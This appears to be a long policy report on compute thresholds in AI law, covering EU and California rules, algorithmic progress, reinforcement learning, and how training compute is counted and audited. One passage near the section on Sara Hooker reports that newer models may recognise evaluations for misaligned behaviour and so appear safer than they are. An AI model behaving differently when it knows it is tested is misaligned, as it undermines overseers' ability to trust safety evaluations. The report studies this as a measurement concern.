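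Compute has a smaller advantage over training cost. A dollar threshold is easy to understand and protects small developers directly, whereas a compute threshold protects them only while compute is expensive. As chip prices fall, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, but larger models escape a fixed cost threshold. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a $100 million threshold would exempt models trained with twice as much compute after about two years, and those models would be more capable still if training methods also improved. The choice therefore depends on whether a lawmaker worries more about burdening small firms, which favors cost, or about what models can do, which favors compute. Cost is also harder to measure, because some developers may get discounts or own their chips. SB 1047 would have addressed this by using average cloud prices.

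The number of users is a good guide to the harm that comes from widespread dependence. If hundreds of millions of people rely on a model and it fails or gives biased answers, the damage could be large even if the model took little compute to train. The EU includes the number of users in its criteria for designating models, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. But a developer doesn't know how many users a model will have until after its release, which is too late for a first filter. The number of users also doesn't indicate what a thief might do with an unreleased model. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute, so that the law also catches the most widely used models.

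### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to companies rather than models. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025, includes sample wording for a law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

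Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in principle but object to compute because the features that make a model powerful keep changing. The group of companies at the frontier changes slowly, and legislators can follow it without much technical knowledge. They think AI developers are more like banks than drugs. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole.

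Some dangers also do not come from any particular model. A developer might guard a secret training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. A rule that applies to companies can cover these dangers. It also avoids disputes about when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company can report on its models' capabilities at regular intervals instead of at each release. And it offers another way to decide which models need testing, since the law could require a covered company to test all its leading models.

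A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. Their sample wording raises another difficulty because it defines the relevant research partly by its aim of producing models with broad abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition. A large technology company would have to decide which of its AI projects have that aim, and a regulator would have to check the decision, which may be no easier than counting operations.

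A more serious objection is that a company threshold would miss small developers. At Clark's 2024 prices, $1 billion would pay for about fourteen runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a company could train a model above the American state thresholds and remain far below the spending limit.

The month before the Carnegie paper came out, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request, raised the same concern about company thresholds in general. It cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a hugely influential model. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI may be small by some measures, such as number of employees, while a threshold based on company size could catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research largely avoids the last two problems, but it could still miss a small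 company that builds an influential model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They maintain that the leading companies would still need separate rules, because the most advanced models would pose risks that other models do not.

They also consider a compromise in which training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. About two months later, California adopted much the same design in SB 53, under which some of a frontier developer's duties, such as not retaliating against safety staff, apply to its conduct in general. A law can therefore regulate companies rather than models and still use compute to determine which companies it covers.

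A proposal on the legal site Lawfare also focuses on companies. It would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with a right of appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation would still need a criterion for deciding who is a frontier developer.

### Combining criteria

The California working group sorted thresholds by what they measure, which could be the developer, the cost of building the model (including compute), the model's properties, or its impact on the public. It named no single best criterion and advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. To protect start-ups, they might exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse, they might use the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If they fear large-scale disruption, they might use a measure of how widely people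 use the model.

Lawmakers then have to ask when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The working group took outside checking seriously because an earlier AI policy in New York had let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and non-compliance was widespread. It argued that outsiders may be able to repeat a developer's tests, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Heim and Koessler thought tests were harder to verify than compute, because evaluators need more information about the model and more expertise. Which is easier to check probably depends on whether the model is public. Anyone can run a published test on a released model, but for an unreleased one, a cloud company's records may be the only evidence held outside the developer.

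*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends against using training compute alone. The working group accepted that compute may still be the most attractive cost measure, since the amount of data and the money spent are difficult to compare between developers. But different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, training methods improve quickly, and training compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model. The group concluded that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a cheap initial filter. Heim and Koessler take a similar position but are much more enthusiastic about compute thresholds.

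The working group found test results and real-world impact more promising for safety laws, but not yet ready. Lawmakers would first need to know which evaluations to trust. Developers of open models often cannot tell how many people use their models, so someone else, such as the sites that host them, would have to track downloads.

The group had published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who commented on them acknowledged significant flaws. The final version criticized thresholds that rely only on compute more strongly than the draft had. It also advised lawmakers to keep the ability to replace a metric as well as change its value, and cited the EU's list of alternative criteria as an example of flexibility.

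SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the final version of the working group's report, addresses one of the group's objections to company thresholds. The law doesn't cover a large manufacturer that experiments with AI unless it trains a model above the compute threshold. It does less about small companies with powerful models, which have the basic duties at most.

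## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP each, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These included models that advanced the frontier, and some took far less compute. McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. A law that relied on 10^26 FLOP alone could therefore miss powerful models, which he said had already happened in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

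The disclosure, as IT之家 reports it, includes no figure for any particular model and doesn't identify which ones were below the threshold. Since it refers only to "most" models, a few could have been above it, possibly the strongest. It is also unclear whether McCandlish's count included reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards it for good results.

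Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had given a much higher figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models. He was objecting to a proposed threshold of 10^25, which he said was about a hundred times lower, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Epoch AI's May 2026 list has only three models above 10^26, which fits McCandlish's account better, but the list omits models whose compute Epoch could not estimate. Both men could also be right if other companies use far more compute than Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than they do, or if Sacks meant only the very largest models.

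Outsiders cannot settle this question because leading developers keep the necessary numbers secret. If someone's guesses for a model's active parameters and training tokens were each three times too high, their compute estimate would be nine times too high, which is nearly the tenfold gap between 10^26 and 10^27. Estimating compute from hardware is no easier. At the speed Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 chips, 100,000 chips would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days and 10^27 in 289 days. A large company could do either, and outsiders can't see how much of a cluster's time went into the released model rather than experiments or serving customers.

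The forum analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Claude Mythos, a model that scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify but withheld the details as sensitive. The analysis suggests that more training compute was another likely cause, but it had no better source for the amount than one researcher's speculation.

### Algorithmic progress

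McCandlish's explanation rests on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with C₀ operations, and the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years a developer needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

With r = 3, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A model with that ability would then use a tenth of the compute set by the American states' threshold but be no less dangerous than the original.

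The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it by training small models on various combinations of the publicly known methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

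A faster rate comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold improvement. Over about two years, that works out to an improvement of between five and six times a year. But some of the time saved comes from keeping the chips busier, which doesn't reduce the number of operations counted toward a threshold.

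The table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column is for an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the US order.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han's results, combined) | 3.6 years | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times (illustration) | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5.5 times (training contest) | 1.4 years | 5 × 10^23 |

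Even at the slowest of these rates, after three years a model trained with far less compute than the threshold could do what originally required training at the threshold. At the fastest, a training run costing about $350,000 at Clark's 2024 prices could now produce the same ability.

Both measurements come from training runs far below the frontier. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, and they give reasons to expect a different result at scale. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the training text carefully, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think efficiency was not the main contribution of the new model designs, because much of the research went into preventing common failures in very large training runs, such as unstable parameter updates or chips running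 out of memory.

The rate may also be rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside. METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. If algorithmic progress had also doubled its pace, the training compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, going from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in just over a year. But algorithmic progress may not have sped up that much, because a company's models can also improve faster when it buys more compute.

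### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining used to account for nearly all of a model's training compute and for most of what it could do. Since 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, especially to produce reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, shows how much a model can gain after pretraining. He explains that a model's pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.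 IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was larger and had a clearly better loss, but it scored 12 points below o3. Three of Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, with scores rising from 130 to 140 and hardly any change in loss.

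This is strong evidence against judging a model by its pretraining compute. It is weaker evidence against using total training compute, which under SB 53 includes reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not said how much compute o3's reinforcement learning used. If it used a lot, a full count would put o3 well above GPT-4o, in line with its greater capability, but if it used little, the two models' totals would still be close.

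The best score on the capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. On those three, the best fit was separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast.

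### Inference, distillation and data

Reasoning models also weaken the link between training compute and capability because they use more compute after training. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 operations and a 50,000-token answer takes a hundred times as many. A model trained to use the extra tokens well may solve a problem in the long answer that it would fail in the short one. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so a regulator who knows only that figure can't tell what the model can do when a user pays for longer answers.

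Distillation lets a developer acquire abilities that somebody else paid to create. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimated that if a trillion tokens of output were enough to capture most of what a frontier model can do, a competitor could buy that output for $25 million, at $25 per million tokens, though he said he had no idea whether a trillion was the right number. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on that much text would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate, over five hundred times less than 10^26, not counting the smaller model's own pretraining.

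Frontier developers have responded by hiding their models' chains of reasoning from users. Patel doubts that this will work for long. Much of the value of newer models lies in how they use tools such as code editors, and when a model works on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step. A company that sells a coding product built on another developer's model also learns which final version of the code its users accepted, and can train its own model to produce that version directly. Its model might then become better than the one it copied from, at least at coding.

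Training compute does not reflect data quality. The 6ND estimate counts tokens regardless of their content, so a trillion tokens of duplicated web pages add as much to the total as a trillion tokens of well-chosen text. In Patel and Han's small models, better data improved efficiency more than three times as much as better model designs did, and none of that improvement would have been visible in an operation count.

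### Falling loss at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* is the best evidence so far that a model's loss still matters to what it can do. It provides much less evidence on how far additional compute lowers the loss.

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss. A developer calculates it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4's was 0.91, or about 40%. OpenAI has posed open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model at about 0.76, or 47%. The company expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but can't say what they will be. It has proposed that developers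 agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

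A scaling law alone would not produce such a bend. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall by smaller absolute amounts over time. Either OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, its methods and data improved, or something changed in the measurement. Using the exponent in the 2020 scaling-law paper, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take around 37 times as much compute. This figure is only a rough guide because the exponent comes from much older models trained on web text instead of code. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. It did not publish the compute behind each point on the curve, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

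Some of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects an artefact. thezvi doubts this but mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and the slow progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The test text was also OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could do better on it without improving as much at anything else.

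Comparisons between companies are even harder, because developers use different tokens and test sets. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft suggested that developers could in future report the loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they divide the text into tokens.

The same fall in loss can correspond to different gains in ability, even when the loss is measured perfectly. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the avoidable error, but if the floor were 0.6, it would have removed nearly half. OpenAI expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

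The curve also doesn't reflect the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, but the two models' losses differ little. As thezvi argues, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other post-training.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with loss improving faster than test results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's own evaluations of public models, and METR's capability index does not break from its earlier trend as the loss does. Epoch's index does not either. METR has tentatively suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while many tests let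 a model work through thousands of tokens before it answers. Part of the mismatch may also come from looking only at public models. According to thezvi, the case that Anthropic's progress has kept to its old rate no longer holds once its internal models are included.

### Sara Hooker's critique, two years on

Many of these objections predate the evidence for them. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published the essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Her employer, Cohere, which develops language models, summarised it for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argued that a model's capability depends on its data, post-training and design as well as compute, and that its risk depends heavily on how people use it and what its developer has done to make it safe, not just on what it can do.

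She listed ways to improve a model without much more training compute, and some of them, such as chains of reasoning, distillation and tool use, became central to the next two years of progress. Her main prediction was that more and more models well below a threshold might outperform models above it while receiving less oversight. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this has happened, at least for the 10^26 threshold.

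Her evidence at the time was weaker than her conclusion. Cohere pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These comparisons use parameter counts, but a small model can take more compute to train than a large one, as Qwen3-8B did compared with GPT-3. They are therefore weak evidence about a threshold on operations.

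Cohere also said that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. That claim was outdated later the same month, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, trained with almost four times the compute of the EU's threshold. The primer also cited studies in which more compute did not improve models or made them worse. Such cases exist, but they have been a poor guide to frontier models, where OpenAI credits compute as one of the main causes of its 2026 results.

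Cohere also warned that developers might design models to stay under a threshold. This is hard for outsiders to detect, because a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could have been avoiding the law or could have found a method that needs less compute. Anthropic, at least, does not seem to want its models to be exempt, because it has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of them.

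Anthropic's recent models offer slight evidence for Hooker's point about the gap between capability and risk. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better, gave 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. If the scores are right, the larger model is less prone to misaligned behaviour, even though it can do more damage. Kaplan cautions that newer models are better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could make them look safer than they are.

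### Does compute still pick out the leaders?

Someone who defends compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold go out of date, but the companies with the most compute can usually use the better methods too, and they gain more from them. If everyone's training becomes three times as efficient, the developer with the largest run should still have the best model. Compute would then identify the leading developers, as long as someone keeps updating the threshold. Patel and Han's view of model design supports this, since methods that mainly make very large runs possible help the largest developers most. McCandlish also says that compute remains an essential basis for AI research.

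The strength of this reply depends on the danger regulators fear. If they fear what nobody has seen before, the leading models are the ones to examine, and a moving threshold would identify them. But a particular ability, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon, is just as dangerous when a cheap model has it two years after the leading models did, and by then many more developers can produce such a model.

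The reply also assumes that good methods spread quickly. Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than its competitors puts that in doubt, because if one company kept more efficient methods secret, the same number of operations would produce models of different ability at different companies. Going by Sacks's figure, Anthropic's methods would need to be about 12 times as efficient for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP to match a competitor's at 10^27, which is 2.3 years of progress at threefold a year. A lead that long seems unlikely, because researchers often change employers. Perhaps 10^27 is too high for most of the leading models, or the two figures count different things. A two- or threefold advantage is more plausible, and it would be enough to put some of the best models on the wrong side of a threshold, though still within a factor of ten of it.

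Developers could settle much of this question by publishing each model's total training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately, next to its scores on a common set of tests. Researchers could then count how many of the ten most capable models in a given half-year were also among the ten trained with the most compute. They could also find the least compute used to reach a given score each year, to measure algorithmic progress at the frontier, where existing estimates are weakest. The tests would have to allow every model the same inference compute, or a model that used more would seem to have been better trained. Adding each model's loss per byte on a shared text would show whether the link between compute and loss or the link between loss and ability is weakening.

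The European Commission already receives notifications from providers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP, so it may be able to do part of this confidentially. But those notifications don't cover models below the threshold. To find out how many of those are capable, someone would have to collect the same figures from developers who have no duty to report them.

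## How is training compute counted?

Developers calculate their own training compute under both EU and California law. A provider that notifies the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP must report its estimate to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. California has no such rule, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to include training compute in the information they publish about a new frontier model. Two developers with identical training runs could reach different totals because the calculation involves assumptions and the laws don't fully specify what to include.

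### Two methods

The European Commission describes two ways to make the estimate in its July 2025 guidelines. The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models that comes to the 6ND estimate. The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

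Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40%.

10^4 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of California's. The same chips would take 289 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

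Developers can easily record chips and hours, but utilisation is harder to measure because chips sit idle while waiting for data, other chips or repairs. In one example, the Commission estimated that an unnamed language model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and an assumed 50% utilisation. By the 6ND estimate, reaching that figure would take about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the most used for any other model in the Commission's examples. Either the real utilisation was far below 50%, or much of the chip time went to something other than training passes through that model.

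A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the format it trained in.

The architecture method can underestimate compute when the training passages are long, because 6ND leaves out attention. The Commission offers the formula for "large" models, and its footnote tests whether a model is large enough by comparing the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Practically every language model passes that test. The footnote appears to be a mistake, because "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) used the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, which is far smaller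 than the number of parameters. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds about 4% to the 6ND estimate with passages of 8,000 tokens, but about two-thirds with passages of 128,000.

The two methods can also give different totals even when the developer's measurements are perfect. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A hardware count includes the extra third unless the developer subtracts it, and 6ND never includes it. The Commission lets providers leave it out. SB 53 doesn't say whether to include it, so a run that 6ND puts at 8 × 10^25 FLOP might count as either 8 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, and the higher figure is above California's threshold.

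The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and it expects the provider to document its assumptions. If a provider reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. This matters most close to a threshold, because a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.2 × 10^25.

### What goes into the total

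California's SB 53, enacted as the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), counts compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It does not define "material modifications". The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which, according to its preamble, covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. From this, the European Commission derived the general rule that a provider should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

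The table compares the two texts. The EU column applies to the 10^25 threshold.

| Item | Counts under the EU guidelines? | Counts under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No, if only the staff learned from them | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Unclear |
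| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Unclear |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | Unclear |
| Training the models that go into a merged model | Yes | Unclear |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Unclear |
| Low-precision operations | Yes, equally | Yes |
| Integer operations | Unclear | Yes |

For the lower EU threshold of 10^23, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. A model can therefore have two official compute totals. The end point for counting is also unsettled. The preamble refers to activities before deployment, but the Commission wants providers to keep tracking their compute throughout the model's life. It treats all of a provider's later work on a model, including updates after release, as development of the same model.

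These rules still seem to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, probably by mistake, but it describes the 2025 criterion. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an overview archived in April 2026, mentions no revision.

Failed runs can add a lot to the compute total. Clark assumed that they added 50% to the cost. If they added the same percentage to the operations, a main run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would become 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission excludes experiments that contributed only to people's knowledge, but it doesn't expressly deal with a run that crashes halfway. After a crash, the developer usually restarts from the last saved copy of the parameters and loses the work done since. The lost work contributed nothing to the finished model, so it presumably doesn't count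 under the Commission's general rule. A hardware count will include it unless someone subtracts the lost hours. In California, the answer depends on whether the lost work is part of the "original training run".

Synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model generates for use in training, can take more compute to generate than to train on. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for generating all 100. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of practice solutions, and the developer trains the same model on the best tenth. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, while training on the selected tenth takes only 6 × 10^23. Counting only the training would therefore include less than a quarter of the 2.6 × 10^24 total.

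Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because the model makes many attempts at each task. SB 53 does not specify whether the compute spent on the attempts counts, or only the compute spent on adjusting the parameters afterwards. Under the EU guidelines, a provider may leave out the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts, but there is no rule about the compute used to run that model.

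The two legal texts leave the most room for argument over distillation. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. But the text the teacher generates is synthetic data, so the compute used to generate it counts unless the data is public. A teacher with 400 billion parameters would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, over four times the compute needed to train a student with 30 billion parameters on them. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may not know how many parameters it has and so may be unable to calculate the compute used to generate the data.

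Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks California may have to count a teacher model's training toward the total for a student model distilled from it, because the student can rival its teacher after far less training. He concedes that this would blur the line between one model and another, and that the compute would be hard to trace. It would also make the total a poorer measure of the compute used to train the student. A company that distilled ten small models from one large teacher would count the teacher's training ten times.

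Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. The Commission adds up the compute behind all of them but doesn't explain whether a pretraining run they share counts once or once per model. For example, two versions of a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain might each be fine-tuned with another 10^24 FLOP and then merged. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the shared run counts once and 1.4 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since the chips did the work only once. SB 53 might cover merging as a "material modification", but the law refers to modifying "a preceding foundation model", and a merged model has at least two.

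### Modifying another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained, so the rules must specify whose compute counts. The European Commission set the threshold for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider at a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more operations in a larger model, so under a fixed number, a minor change to a large model could count as much as a major change to a small one.

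The fraction is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it. A company whose modification reaches it has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

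The fallback for a company that doesn't know the original model's training compute can be much stricter. Under the one-third rule, a company could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider. Under the fallback, it would become a provider at a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth as much. It can also be unclear who is modifying the model when a customer fine-tunes it through the original provider's online service. The Commission suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

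SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Curl reads the law as counting the original model's compute even when another company trained it, and gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and the combined compute exceeded 10^26, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the model's compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure. But Curl warns that if the original compute didn't count, companies could offer products with near-frontier abilities under little oversight.

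Another part of SB 53 supports a narrower reading, because it requires that the frontier developer itself "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. Airbnb would have used only the compute for its fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of 10^26. On this reading, a fine-tuned model could be a frontier model even if the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer. Curl would count all the compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. He hopes California's Department of Technology will adopt such a definition, although SB 53 only lets the department recommend one to the legislature.

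### Who can check the figure

A cloud company's billing records supply every quantity in the hardware method except utilisation, so they give an upper limit on the total. In the example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, the chips could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so this rental alone could not have produced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the whole rental was used to train one model, 13% utilisation would have been enough to pass 10^25.

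An auditor with access to the developer's records could use both methods, calculating one total from the training code and data logs and another from the chip logs. If the two differed by more than crashes and recalculation could explain, the auditor would know to look for computation missing from one of the totals. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that one new California law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and another, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law is specifically about compute.

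In November 2026, a panel of experts advising Governor Newsom recommended stricter oversight of AI developers. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that developers would no longer choose their own. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This is different from the compute used to train any one model, and the state would need new rules for counting it.

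In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must include the computational resources used in training in their technical documentation, which the European Commission can request through its AI Office. The office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, copyright and summaries of training data, not compute. Providers risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

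If a developer's answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes draft procedural rules on access to a model's parameters and source code. The Commission would also need the training records, because it can't tell from a copy of the model how many tokens the developer used.

California's Department of Technology will have to consider the same problem. Its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by January 1, 2027, and the Legislature told it to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

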